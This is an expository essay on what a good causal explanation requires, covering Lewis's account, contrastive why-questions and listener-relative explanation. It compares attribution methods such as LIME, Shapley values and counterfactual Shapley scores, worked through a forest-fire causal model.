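# What a good causal explanation of an event must satisfy: admissibility, explanatory power and normality

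## Causes, causal models and attribution scores

To explain an event causally is to say why it happened by giving information about its causes. Nearly every event has many causes, but people mention only one or two when they explain it. If asked why a forest burned, they will probably cite lightning, a drought or a careless camper. Hardly anyone mentions the oxygen in the air, although the forest would not have burned without it.

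Philosophers have long argued over what makes a causal explanation correct, and psychologists have run experiments on which causes people prefer to cite. More recently, computer scientists have written formulas that score each candidate cause by its contribution to the event. *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions* (Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim, 2025) proposes three requirements for such scores. Roughly, only factors that could have made a difference should get credit, every such factor should get a nonzero score, and unusual causes should count for more. The paper is motivated by the need to explain machine-learning systems, but nothing in the requirements limits them to machines, and its examples include forest fires, flu shots and exam scores.

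### Finding causes and choosing among them

The three requirements concern explanations of single events, such as why this match lit, rather than of what many events have in common, such as why matches light when struck. In *Causal Explanation* (1986), the philosopher David Lewis thought these two explanations were not very different, since both mention friction, small hot spots, and a compound that gives off oxygen when heated. But the fact that smoking causes lung cancer leaves open whether it caused a particular smoker's cancer. Most theories that analyse causation by what would have happened otherwise also concern single events, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001).

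Finding the causes of an event is also different from choosing which of them to mention. The philosopher of science Michael Strevens builds part of this distinction into his theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes. When a window shatters, there are a huge number of physical influences, most of which affect only exactly how the glass breaks. Strevens drops those and keeps the ones that matter to whether the window breaks at all. Several usually remain, such as the throw, the weight of the rock and the thinness of the pane, so someone giving a one-sentence explanation still has to choose among them.

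### Lewis: explaining as giving information

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, defines what makes one event a cause of another and leaves aside how people choose among an event's causes. He builds on David Hume's remark that if the cause had not been, the effect never had existed. On his definition, one actual event depends causally on another if it would not have occurred without the other. To judge what would have occurred, he considers the possible situations that most resemble the actual one but lack the supposed cause. One event is a cause of another if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second. He needs the chain because the last event in it may not depend on the first. If a second event would not have occurred without the first, nor a third without the second, then the first is a cause of the third, even if something else would have brought about the third in the first's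 absence.

Lewis deliberately made this notion of cause broad enough to include almost everything. People single out one cause as "the" cause because it is abnormal, under human control, good or bad, or simply what they want to talk about. Lewis wrote, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." He asked what makes something one of the causes at all.

In the 1986 paper, Lewis applies this inclusive notion to explanation, arguing that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". His example is a car crash caused by an icy road, a bald tire, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an approaching car together. Each of these had its own causes, so the crash's history also includes the building of the road and the birth of the driver's grandmother. One person blames the tire, another the drink, and another the upbringing that made the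 driver reckless. For Lewis, they disagree about which part of the history matters most to some inquiry, not about what caused the crash. The part that matters most might be the most remarkable one, or one that someone could remedy or deserves blame for. Beyond these examples, he does not say how to choose.

An explanation can therefore be partial, or even negative. If a spy was in the room when a head of state dropped dead, but only by coincidence, saying so is informative because it rules out a plot from the death's causal history.

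The leading view before this came from Carl Hempel, who held that explaining an event ideally means deriving its occurrence, by a valid argument, from laws of nature and particular facts. Such an argument can be valid without citing any cause of the event. Lewis lists the well-known counterexamples, including a man who takes birth control pills. From the law that nobody who takes the pills becomes pregnant, it follows that he will not become pregnant, but the pills are not the reason. In another case, a single broadcast puts the same beer advertisement on two television sets. Given suitable laws, the picture on one set can be used to derive the picture on the other, though neither caused the other.

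Lewis accepted that a derivation explains an event when its premises happen to present causes of that event, but he rejected the view that anything less than a complete derivation falls short. Hempel had compared a vague causal statement to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere. Lewis replied that the treasure is scattered over the sea bed, and that each coin is worth having even though nobody will ever collect them all. This matters for scoring because a list of scores is also a partial summary of a causal history, and someone has to decide what such a summary must include.

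### A forest fire in three equations

Scores need something more exact than a story about a crash. A structural causal model is a set of equations that fix each variable by way of other variables and of unobserved background factors, together with probabilities for those background factors. Lee and colleagues use a small one for a forest fire:

- lightning strikes with probability 0.01;
- the forest is dry with probability 0.5;
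- fire = (lightning and dryness) or another source, where another source, such as a campfire, is present with probability 0.05.

The three chance factors are independent of one another. A unit is one complete setting of them. There are eight units, and the equations determine everything else about each. The last column of the table shows whether there would have been a fire in that same unit without lightning.

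| Lightning | Dry | Other source | Probability | Fire | Fire without lightning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 0.47025 | no | no |
| no | no | yes | 0.02475 | yes | yes |
| no | yes | no | 0.47025 | no | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.02475 | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.00475 | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.00025 | yes | yes |
| yes | yes | no | 0.00475 | yes | no |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.00025 | yes | yes |

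To fill in that last column, we make an intervention by replacing the equation for lightning with "no lightning". We keep the other equations and the unit's background factors the same, then work out the fire again. The result is a counterfactual, the value a variable would have had in the same unit if some other variable had been different. In symbols, Y<sub>x</sub>(u) is the value of Y in unit u after an intervention that sets X to x.

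Lightning changes the outcome in one row only, where the forest is dry and no other source is present.

### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

We can use the same model to answer questions at three levels, called Pearl's hierarchy after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The arithmetic on the fire shows why it matters to keep the levels separate.

At the level of seeing, a person observes something and revises a probability. Fire breaks out in 5.475% of cases. Lightning struck in about 9.6% of those cases, compared with 1% of all cases, so observing a fire makes lightning nearly ten times as probable.

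At the level of doing, a person changes something. If a ranger sets the forest alight, the probability that lightning struck stays at 1%, since fires do not cause lightning. If a device prevented all lightning, the share of cases with a fire would drop from 5.475% to 5%.

A counterfactual question starts from a case that has already happened. Suppose we know only that a forest has burned. It would almost certainly have burned without lightning too, because most fires in this model come from the other source. Only about 8.7% of the burned forests would have escaped. The 95% figure also concerns a world without lightning, but it is much higher because it covers all forests, including those that did not burn.

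To calculate the answer for a single case, we first use the evidence to discard the units it rules out, then intervene on the remaining units and work out the result in each. More evidence can change the answer a great deal. If we learn that lightning struck and the forest was dry, only two units remain, the last two rows of the table. Lightning and dryness would have produced the fire with or without a campfire, so the fire is no evidence for a campfire, and the probability of a campfire remains 5%. There is therefore a 95% probability that this forest would not have burned without lightning.

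Knowledge at one level does not generally settle questions at the next. Two models can make the same predictions about everything observable but different predictions about the effect of an intervention, and Lee and colleagues cite a theorem to that effect. This problem does not arise in the fire example because the equations are given.

### The but-for test

In law, a but-for cause is a factor without which the event would not have happened, with everything else in the unit left to run its course. Lightning is a but-for cause of the fire in unit u when there is a fire in u and the intervention "no lightning" would prevent it. In the notation above, the total effect of lightning in that unit is Y<sub>1</sub>(u) − Y<sub>0</sub>(u), the difference between the outcome with lightning and the outcome without it. This effect equals 1 where lightning is a but-for cause of the fire.

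Given lightning, dryness and fire, lightning and dryness each pass the test with probability 0.95, because if either were absent, the fire would occur only if there were another source. Lee and colleagues first state the effect of lightning as 1, which is right only for the unit without another source. Their later, fuller treatment gives 0.95.

The but-for test has trouble with the remaining 5%, shown in the bottom row of the table, where lightning strikes, the forest is dry and a campfire is also burning. Either the lightning or the campfire would start a fire without the other. No single factor is a but-for cause of this fire, even though the fire clearly has causes. Such backup causes, which philosophers have studied for decades, are one reason why a score cannot simply be the result of a but-for test on each factor in turn.

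### Scores, and what to ask of them

An attribution is a rule that scores each candidate cause for its contribution to the event. It takes a causal model and a precise why-question, which names the event, the candidates and the evidence, and returns one or more numbers for each candidate. A positive score means, roughly, that the candidate pushed towards the outcome, and a negative score means that it pushed against it.

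Attribution scores are attractive because they are brief. Factors can act in combination, so a full account would have to describe the effect of every combination, and twenty candidates have more than a million. A person can read twenty scores. But any rule that reduces a million effects to twenty numbers loses information, and different rules lose different information. The probability of passing the but-for test is one such attribution, and it gives lightning and dryness 0.95 each, while other rules give them different scores. Lee and colleagues propose their requirements as a way to judge between such rules.

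Causal admissibility requires that a factor score zero if it could not have made a difference to the event in any case consistent with the evidence. For example, suppose someone adds a church bell in a distant town to the fire model, and the bell has no influence on anything in the forest. The bell must score zero, no matter how often it rang on days with fires.

A rule that gives every factor a score of zero would be admissible but useless. Explanatory power therefore requires that a factor get a non-zero score whenever some admissible attribution gives it one.

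Normality affects the size of a cause's score, so a more abnormal cause scores further from zero than it would if it were more usual. Lightning and dryness were equally necessary to the fire, but lightning strikes in one case in a hundred and dryness is present in half of cases, so most people would name the lightning as the cause.

Lee and colleagues present admissibility as a consequence of Lewis's view, since a score for something outside the causal history is misinformation about that history. In their main text they credit this view to his 1973 paper, but it appears in his 1986 paper. Normality comes from psychology, mainly from Daniel Kahneman's idea that a cause must be something that could easily have been otherwise.

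Lewis supports the three requirements unevenly. He says an explanation can be bad because its information about the causal history is false, or because that information is true but amounts to very little. Admissibility guards against this kind of falsehood, and explanatory power partly guards against giving too little information. Normality bears on which of several causes people single out. In 1973 Lewis named abnormality as one ground for this choice but declined to theorise about how the choice is made. By 1986 he made it depend on what the person asking wants to know. A forest manager who wants to prevent the next fire can clear dry brush but can do nothing about lightning, so the brush may well be the better answer for her, even though it is the more commonplace cause. Whether people still tend to prefer abnormal causes in general is a question for experiments.

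The requirements are also recent. The 2025 document is a technical report, R-135 in the lab's series, and seems to have no peer-reviewed version so far, so its theorems rest on the proofs in its own appendix. Lee and colleagues also devised one of the scoring rules they compare, and they conclude that theirs is the only one to meet all three requirements.

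## Stating the question an explanation is meant to answer

Suppose someone asks why a country's economy grew by 2 percent last year. Lee and colleagues point out that the right answer may differ between a person who expected 5 percent and a person thinking of countries in recession. In an invented example, the economy would have grown by 2 percent without any change of policy. A new tariff took off 3 points and a tax cut added 3, so growth was still 2 percent. A neighbouring country brought in the same tariff without the tax cut, and its economy shrank by 1 percent. For the first person, the answer is the tariff, which explains why growth was 2 percent rather than 5. For the second, it is the tax cut, which explains why the economy grew by 2 percent while the neighbour's shrank.

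Nobody can judge an explanation until the question is fixed. Fixing it means settling the contrast, the candidate causes, the evidence about the case, what the listener already knows, and the baseline to compare each cause against.

### The contrast

The contrast, or foil, is the alternative outcome that the person asking has in mind. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that every why-question has one. As Miller (2021) summarises his view in *Contrastive explanation*, someone who asks why P happened wants to know why P happened rather than some set of alternatives, and assumes that P happened and the alternatives did not. The philosopher Alan Garfinkel used the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly told a journalist that he robbed banks because that was where the money was. This explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the journalist presumably wanted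 to know why he robbed anything.

The same true cause can explain why an event happened rather than one alternative, but not why it happened rather than another. An earlier survey, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018), gives the example of Elizabeth, who opened a door because she was hot. This explains why she didn't leave the door shut, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, because being hot would also have explained turning it on.

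Dennis Temple objected that contrasts add nothing new, because "Why P rather than Q?" is just the ordinary question "Why P and not Q?" Peter Lipton replied that answering the ordinary question requires explaining both P and not-Q, whereas answering the contrastive question requires only citing a difference between them. His difference condition is that the answer should cite a cause of P that has no counterpart in the history of not-Q.

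Lewis had made a similar proposal, in which an explanation cites a cause of the event that would not have been part of the alternative's history. By this test, Monash University's invitation explains why he visited Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979, because it would not have been part of the history of a trip to Oxford. If Oxford had invited him as well, the Monash invitation would still pass Lewis's test but would no longer explain his choice. It would fail Lipton's test, because the Oxford invitation would be its counterpart.

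Miller turns Lipton's condition into a definition for structural causal models. His example is a program that identifies small creatures from their features. In its simplified table, bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. A contrastive cause pairs the actual value of a feature with the value that would have contributed to the other outcome. The stinger and the wings therefore explain why the program answered "bee" rather than "fly", but the legs do not. Someone who knows only the number of wings can answer this question satisfactorily, but could not give all the causes of the answer "bee".

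Miller also proves that if P and Q are the only possible outcomes, the ordinary causes of P involve exactly the features that the contrastive answer cites. So Temple was right that a contrastive question can become an ordinary one, but only with an extra assumption about which outcomes are possible.

Miller distinguishes questions about an imagined alternative from questions about a second case that occurred. Someone who expected 5 percent growth is asking the first kind, and someone comparing two countries is asking the second. To answer the second kind, the explainer can look up what happened in the other case instead of working out a hypothetical one.

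Miller surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly from philosophy and psychology, and concluded that people want explanations relative to a contrast, even when they leave it unstated. The psychologist Denis Hilton had argued that people explain why a puzzling event happened in this case but not in some contrasting case. Research showing that people tend to ask about unexpected events fits this view, since a surprised person usually expected something else. But this evidence better supports the claim that people typically ask for a contrast than the claim that they always do. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller also discusses, deny that every plain question has an unstated contrast. They think that people sometimes ask out of curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and then want an unbroken causal story.

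### The why-query

Lee and colleagues replace the ordinary question with a why-query. Given a causal model, the short form has three parts:

- the explanandum, Y = y, which is the event to explain;
- the candidate causes, X, which cannot include Y itself;
- the evidence, E = e, which includes the fact that Y = y.

They write this as Why(y | e; X), or as Why(y | x) when the evidence is the values of all the candidates and the outcome. For the forest fire, the query is why the forest burned, given that lightning struck and the forest was dry, with lightning and dryness as the candidates.

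The query has no separate place for the contrast. Lee and colleagues say that naming the event also specifies the possible contrasts, since these are the other values that Y could have taken. That is enough for the fire, where the only alternative is no fire, but not for their own growth example, because 5 percent and minus 1 percent are both other values of the same variable, and the query is identical for both people.

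One can repair this by changing the event to be explained, but someone has to do so before any scoring begins. If the event is "growth was below 5 percent", only the tariff passes the but-for test, and if it is "growth was above zero", only the tax cut does.

The choice of candidates matters just as much. If lightning is the only candidate, "because of the lightning" may be a complete answer, and if dryness is the only candidate, so may "because the forest was dry". Lee and colleagues acknowledge that much of the difficulty of answering an everyday why-question lies in finding a suitable set of candidates, but they require the query to supply that set. A factor outside the set gets no score, however much it mattered. If the distant church bell were the only candidate cause of the fire, a score of zero for the bell would be admissible and would leave no actual cause in the set without credit,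 but it would tell the listener almost nothing about the fire.

The evidence is what the explainer has observed, and it is separate from the candidates, which are the factors she imagines changing. In the fire model, lightning is a good answer if she knows that it struck a dry forest, but a poor one if she knows only that the forest burned.

### What the listener already knows

Lee and colleagues also describe a patient with asthma who ends up in hospital after a hard workout. The doctor knows about the asthma, the patient's gym partner knows about the workout, and both ask why the patient is in hospital. The doctor should hear about the workout and the gym partner about the asthma, although the event and its causes are the same.

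To allow for this, the general why-query has a fourth part, the listener's prior evidence, E′ = e′. The query is written Why(y | e′ → e; X), where the arrow runs from what the listener knows to what the explainer knows.

The listener's knowledge then affects the answer through the baseline, which is the alternative value against which a cause's actual value is compared (the contrast, by comparison, concerns the outcome). Lee and colleagues draw the baseline at random according to how often each value occurs, rather than always comparing lightning with no lightning. For someone who knows nothing about the case, the baseline is "no lightning" 99% of the time and "not dry" 50% of the time. If the listener already knows that lightning struck, every draw includes lightning, so the comparison shows no difference.

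The table applies this to a fire in a dry forest struck by lightning. Each number is the probability that the baseline lacks the factor, multiplied by the 0.95 probability that the factor was necessary for the fire. These numbers are the effects of changing one factor at a time, not yet full attribution scores.

| What the listener already knows | Lightning | Dryness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.94 | 0.48 |
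| Lightning struck | 0 | 0.48 |
| The forest was dry | 0.94 | 0 |
| Lightning struck and the forest burned | 0 | 0.05 |
| The forest was dry and it burned | 0.79 | 0 |

The first three rows match what Lee and colleagues recommend, which is to stress dryness to someone who knows about the lightning, and vice versa. The last two rows show a difficulty, because people who ask why a forest burned already know that it burned. Someone who also knows that lightning struck can infer that the forest was probably dry, so dryness loses most of its score. If only asthma and a workout together could have put the patient in hospital, the doctor could deduce the workout, so its score would be zero.

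Lee and colleagues include the hospital stay in what the doctor and the gym partner know, but in their forest example they leave the fire out of what the listener knows. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) describes an earlier solution by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. He judged an explanation by whether it would have made the event less surprising to the listener before the listener learned that it had happened. Setting the baseline by that earlier state of knowledge would give the numbers in the second and third rows.

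### Explanation as help for a listener

Harding and colleagues start with the listener. In one of their examples, Alice comes back from a work trip and Bob asks why she is so tanned. She says she was in Rome. Bob can infer that Rome was sunny and that she spent time outside. If he knew that it had rained there all week, or already knew about the trip, her answer would be worse, even though the causes of the tan would be the same.

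They model such exchanges in steps. A literal listener assigns probabilities to several possible situations. When he hears "because of A", he rules out every situation in which A was not an actual cause of the event. A speaker who knows the truth predicts this and chooses the answer that will lead him to act best, allowing for the effort of saying and understanding it. A more sophisticated listener also reasons about why she chose that answer. An explanation's goodness is the payoff this listener can expect after hearing it, minus the payoff he could expect without it.

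For example, a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob knows both facts but does not know whether such fires need thatch, drought, both, or at least one of the two. He considers these four possibilities equally likely. He also has a thatched roof and is deciding whether to replace it. Replacing it is worth 0 to him. Keeping it is worth 1 if thatch plays no part in fires and −1 if it does, so its expected value is −1/2.

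In fact, such a fire needs both thatch and drought. If Alice cites the thatch, Bob can rule out drought alone as the cause, and the expected value of keeping his roof falls to −1. If she cites the drought, he can rule out thatch alone as the cause, and the value rises to −1/3. Both answers remove one of four equally likely possibilities, so they are equally informative, but the answer about thatch is more useful. This advantage depends on Bob sometimes choosing the worse option, which the model allows. But in most of their examples, Harding and colleagues assume that people always choose the better option. Such a person would replace the roof whatever Alice said.

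The same approach accounts for the cases behind an old argument that explanation has no common core. After a fatal crash, a physician may cite bleeding, a lawyer the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder a faulty brake, and a town planner the tall shrubs at the bend. Van Fraassen took such cases to show that what counts as relevant depends on the context. Harding and colleagues reply that all four cite parts of one causal model, and that the audience determines which part is useful. For example, a physician who witnessed the crash and is testifying about whether the driver was distracted should not describe internal injuries.

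Often the speaker does not know what the listener wants to do. For these cases, Harding and colleagues propose a general stand-in called a manipulation game. The listener picks one factor to change and wins a point in each possible case where changing it would alter whether the event happens, with more probable cases counting for more. The account can then be used without a particular decision in mind, but the support for it so far is mostly worked examples with payoffs that Harding and colleagues chose. They present the account as a view to assess and do not defend it fully.

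### Can the requirements leave the listener out?

Admissibility hardly depends on the listener. A listener's ignorance cannot make the church bell a cause of the fire. Harding and colleagues also count "because of A" as true only if A was an actual cause. But which of the actual causes is worth mentioning varies between listeners.

The three requirements can handle this through the choice of baseline, as in the hospital example, when the listener lacks a fact, but not when he knows the facts without knowing how they are connected. For example, Bob knows that the house had a thatched roof and that there was a drought. A baseline that reflects his knowledge therefore always matches what happened, and both factors score zero, even though he still has something important to learn about how they are connected.

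Harding and colleagues also give a case in which a listener should hear about a cause he already knows. Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross. Bob knows that his lateness is one reason, but wonders whether forgetting Charlie's birthday is another. Alice has time to mention only one cause, and she says, "because you were late". Bob can infer that the birthday played no part, since otherwise she would have mentioned it, and he can avoid an awkward apology. A rule that gives known causes a score of zero would have excluded the most useful answer.

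The reply also conflicts with explanatory power, which rules out a score of zero for any factor that an admissible attribution can give a non-zero score. Lightning is such a factor, and it is still a cause of the fire when the listener knows about it, but its listener-based score is zero. Lee and colleagues avoid the conflict because they mainly consider a listener with no prior knowledge. They draw the baseline for their scores from the whole population, and their proofs concern those scores. The three requirements can therefore be reasonable standards for a summary addressed to a newcomer, but they are incomplete for deciding what to tell a particular person. A fuller treatment would need to represent what the listener believes about the causal model as well as about the facts.

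### Parsimony and brevity

In their appendix, Lee and colleagues add a fourth property, parsimony, because a person has to be able to take in an explanation. An attribution is parsimonious if it returns a fixed number of scores for each factor, however many factors there are.

Parsimony rules out a separate score for every combination of factors, but it does not make an explanation short. With a thousand candidate factors, a parsimonious method still returns at least a thousand scores. All the attributions that Lee and colleagues compare meet this condition, because they define an attribution as returning a fixed number of scores per factor. The requirement of explanatory power also works against brevity, because under it a minor cause cannot be dropped by setting its score to zero.

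Miller found that people rarely expect the complete cause of an event and usually settle on one or two causes. He also distinguishes finding and displaying causes from explaining them to someone, and a long table of scores may display causes without explaining them. One could report only the largest scores, but how many to report depends on the listener. In another example from Harding and colleagues, two roommates have each drunk some of Bob's milk, and he wants to ask whoever did it to stop. Naming both takes longer than naming one, but Bob needs both names to know whom to talk to.

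## How the candidate methods compute their scores

Attribution methods can give lightning and dryness different scores even for the same why-query about the forest fire. Some methods compare the fire with what happens in an average forest, and others with what would have happened in the same forest under different conditions. They also differ in how they divide an effect that two factors produce only together.

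Most of these methods come from machine learning, where the event is a trained model's output and the candidates are the model's inputs, or features. Someone who has a loan-approval program can run it on any combination of income and age and see the result. Nobody can test every combination of conditions in a forest, but a causal model of the forest gives the outcome for each one.

### LIME and integrated gradients

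LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) replaces a complicated model with a simple one that behaves similarly near the case in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula's coefficients are the scores. The formula has one coefficient per feature and no term for combinations, so the joint effect of two features ends up in their separate coefficients, in proportions that depend on which copies LIME happened to make.

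Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed in 2017, needs a function smooth enough to have slopes and a single fixed baseline. Imagine moving all the features together, in a straight line, from their baseline values x′ to their actual values x. At each point on the way, the slope of the output with respect to one feature shows how much a small step in that feature contributes. Adding up these contributions gives the feature's score:

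score of feature i = (x<sub>i</sub> − x′<sub>i</sub>) × ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂f/∂x<sub>i</sub> (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) explain in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that these scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output. A feature scores zero if the function does not depend on it.

The fire equation has no slopes, because lightning and dryness are yes-or-no variables. Their product could represent "lightning and dryness", since it equals 1 only when both equal 1. Moving from (0, 0) to (1, 1) then gives each factor a score of ½. The rarity of lightning does not affect these scores, because the baseline is "no lightning and no dryness" however common that combination is.

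### The Shapley value

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's earnings among players who may be worth more in some company than in other company. Write v(S) for what a group S would earn by itself, and let the players join one at a time. Each new arrival changes the earnings by some amount. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders in which the team could form. For two players, A and B, there are two orders, so A's value is

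φ<sub>A</sub> = ½[v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½[v(A and B) − v(B)].

With n players the formula is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out player i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i.

Only this rule satisfies four axioms, which Frye, Rowat and Feige, in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, list as follows:

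- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(everybody) − v(nobody).
- Symmetry: two players who would add the same amount to every group containing neither of them get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any group scores zero.
- Additivity: if one game's earnings are the sum of two other games' earnings, each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in the other two. (Frye and colleagues use a slightly stronger version, linearity, which also covers multiplying a game by a constant.)

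To explain an event, we treat the candidate causes as the players. The axioms do not determine the worth of a group S of causes. It is usually taken to be the expected outcome when the causes in S have their actual values and the rest are left open. There are several ways to leave a cause open, and each produces a different attribution.

The axioms also apply to v rather than to the equation that produces the outcome. Janzing and colleagues discuss a function that adds two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. The first feature equals 2 with probability p and the second with probability q. When both equal 2, their Shapley scores are 1 − p and 1 − q. Sundararajan and Najmi had regarded this as a failure of symmetry, since the two features have the same role in the sum. Janzing and colleagues thought the result made sense, because a value further from its average does more to explain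 why the sum is above average. On their reading the axiom holds, because the two features contribute differently to v. Likewise, lightning and dryness have the same role in the equation for the fire but get very different Shapley scores.

### Observational Shapley values

Observational Shapley values define v(S) as E[Y | x<sub>S</sub>], the average outcome among cases that share the actual values of the factors in S. The best-known version is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee characterise by three properties in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Local accuracy is the same as efficiency, and missingness gives an absent feature a score of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every combination, the feature's score must not fall.

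Janzing and colleagues give a small example in which an input that has no effect on the output wrongly gets a nonzero score. A function returns its first input and ignores its second, but the two inputs are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. Suppose both are 1. The average output is ½ overall, but it is 1 among cases where the second input is 1, because the first must then be 1 as well. Each input therefore gets a score of ¼.

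Because conditional averages are hard to compute, Lundberg and Lee proposed an approximation that fills in the open features from randomly chosen cases, without matching those cases to the known features. Janzing and colleagues argue that this approximation is the right definition. Frye and colleagues object that it can combine "never married" with "husband", and that a model's output for such an impossible person has little meaning. Both points are sound, so the choice depends on what the score is for. The approximation measures how the program responds to its inputs, including combinations it was never meant to handle. The conditional average keeps the cases realistic but gives features credit for mere association.

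Frye and colleagues keep the conditional average but change which orders are counted. Their asymmetric Shapley values use only the orders in which known causes come before their known effects, so a cause also gets credit for what it does through its effects. These values give up the symmetry axiom but keep the other three. In one experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before factors such as marital status and occupation. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, equivalent to roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Because v is still observational, this figure includes any association between sex and the later factors, whatever its source.

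### Interventional Shapley values

Interventional Shapley values use interventions instead of conditioning on observations. They define v(S) as E[Y | do(x<sub>S</sub>)], the average outcome if someone set the factors in S to their actual values. In the example with the copied input, setting the second input to 1 leaves the average output at ½, so the second input scores 0 and the first gets the full ½.

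This idea has two versions. Janzing and colleagues want to explain an algorithm, so they distinguish a feature of the world from the number typed into the program. Typing in a different temperature does not change the season, so the other inputs keep their usual distribution and the intervention amounts to Lundberg and Lee's approximation. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Sijben and colleagues, 2020) instead lets an intervention affect other features as it would in the world, so setting the season also changes the likely temperature.

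In one of their examples, a program predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, and season influences temperature. To use invented numbers, suppose summer days are on average 10 degrees warmer than the yearly mean and each extra degree adds 20 rentals to the prediction. On a summer day 12 degrees above the yearly mean, the program predicts 240 more rentals than average.

| Method | Season | Temperature |
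|---|---|---|
| Interventional, as in Janzing and colleagues | 0 | 240 |
| Interventional, as in Heskes and colleagues | 100 | 140 |
| Asymmetric, with season first | 200 | 40 |

Observational scores would also be 100 and 140 here. The two kinds of score differ when the influence runs the other way, as in a program that predicts hotel occupancy from the season and ignores the temperature. Temperature is then only an effect of the season. Its observational score is still nonzero, because a hot day is evidence of summer, but its interventional score is zero, because making a day hotter would not make it summer.

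The table's first row gives season a score of zero, which correctly describes a program that never uses the season but poorly explains why rentals were high in the city that day. Heskes and colleagues similarly object that this version ignores root causes that act entirely through other factors. Their version is more suitable for explaining a forest fire, where the candidate causes are parts of the world.

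In *On Measuring Causal Contributions via do-interventions* (2022), Jung, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues extend the same formula to outcomes that no available program computes, such as whether a video-streaming company keeps its customers. They call the scores do-Shapley values, and *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) treats this and "causal Shapley value" as two names for one quantity. Jung and colleagues also state four axioms directly in terms of interventions and prove that only do-Shapley values satisfy them all. The scores must add up to the expected outcome under an intervention that sets every factor to its actual value, minus the overall average outcome. A factor that makes no difference under any combination of interventions on the others must score zero, and two factors with the same effects in every combination must score the same. Finally, the scores of any group of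 factors must add up, as nearly as possible, to the effect of intervening on that group.

This is stronger than the usual uniqueness result, which applies only after someone has chosen v. But the choice of v is now built into the axioms. They fix the total at an average over the population, which rules out observational scores and any score whose total depends on what would have happened in one particular case.

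### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

Pearl's probabilities of causation do concern particular cases, though they consider one factor at a time. For a yes-or-no cause X and effect Y, the probability of necessity is the probability that the effect would have been absent without the cause, given that both occurred:

PN = P(Y<sub>X=0</sub> = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1).

The probability of sufficiency starts from cases where neither occurred. It is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the effect:

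PS = P(Y<sub>X=1</sub> = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0).

A third quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), is the share of all cases in which the effect would occur with the cause but not without it. The fire model gives the following values when nothing else is known about the case.

| | Lightning | Dryness |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of necessity | 0.905 | 0.160 |
| Probability of sufficiency | 0.5 | 0.01 |
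| Probability of necessity and sufficiency | 0.475 | 0.0095 |

Dryness has a low probability of necessity because, in this model, most fires in dry forests come from the other source. If the evidence includes both lightning and dryness, the probability of necessity is 0.95 for each. The test for sufficiency starts from a forest with no lightning and no fire. Lightning would have started a fire there if the forest was dry, which has a probability of 0.5. Dryness would have led to a fire only if lightning struck, which has a probability of 0.01.

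Several other measures build on these ideas. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe's actual causal strength combines necessity and sufficiency, weighting them by how normal the cause is. Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause handles backup causes. The probabilistic causal impact in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) extends the effect on the individual case by also holding some of the context fixed.

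### Building a counterfactual score

The counterfactual Shapley values of Lee and colleagues combine the Shapley average with counterfactuals about the case at hand. The method needs an actual unit, u, which must agree with the evidence, and a baseline unit, u′, which is drawn at random from the whole population and is used only to supply alternative values for the candidate causes.

Choose a set Z of candidates. In the actual unit, replace the values of the factors in Z with the values they have in the baseline unit. Everything outside Z, including the background factors, stays with the actual unit and responds as it normally would. The natural total effect of Z is the actual outcome minus the outcome after this replacement:

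NTE(Z) = Y(u) − Y<sub>Z(u′)</sub>(u).

In practice we don't know exactly which unit is the actual one, so we average this difference over all the units that fit the evidence, weighted by their probability given the evidence, and over all baseline units, weighted by how common they are. "Natural" refers to this way of drawing the baseline. All the values in Z come from the same baseline unit, so factors that usually occur together tend to occur together in the baseline too.

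The actual units must be weighted by their probability given the evidence. One equation in the main text of Lee and colleagues' report draws them from the whole population instead, apparently by mistake, since the proofs in the appendix use the evidence. In the fire model, the printed equation would make the total effect of lightning and dryness exactly zero, because it would compare the average forest with itself. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), a later paper by two of the same researchers, includes the evidence in the definition. It uses the scores to work out which of a learning program's actions earned it a reward. The researcher can also choose the baseline, comparing an action with a random one, with the choice of some reference strategy, or with what the program usually does.

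The generalized direct effect of a factor X, given a set Z that does not contain it, is what X adds to the natural total effect:

GDE<sub>Z</sub>(X) = NTE(Z and X) − NTE(Z).

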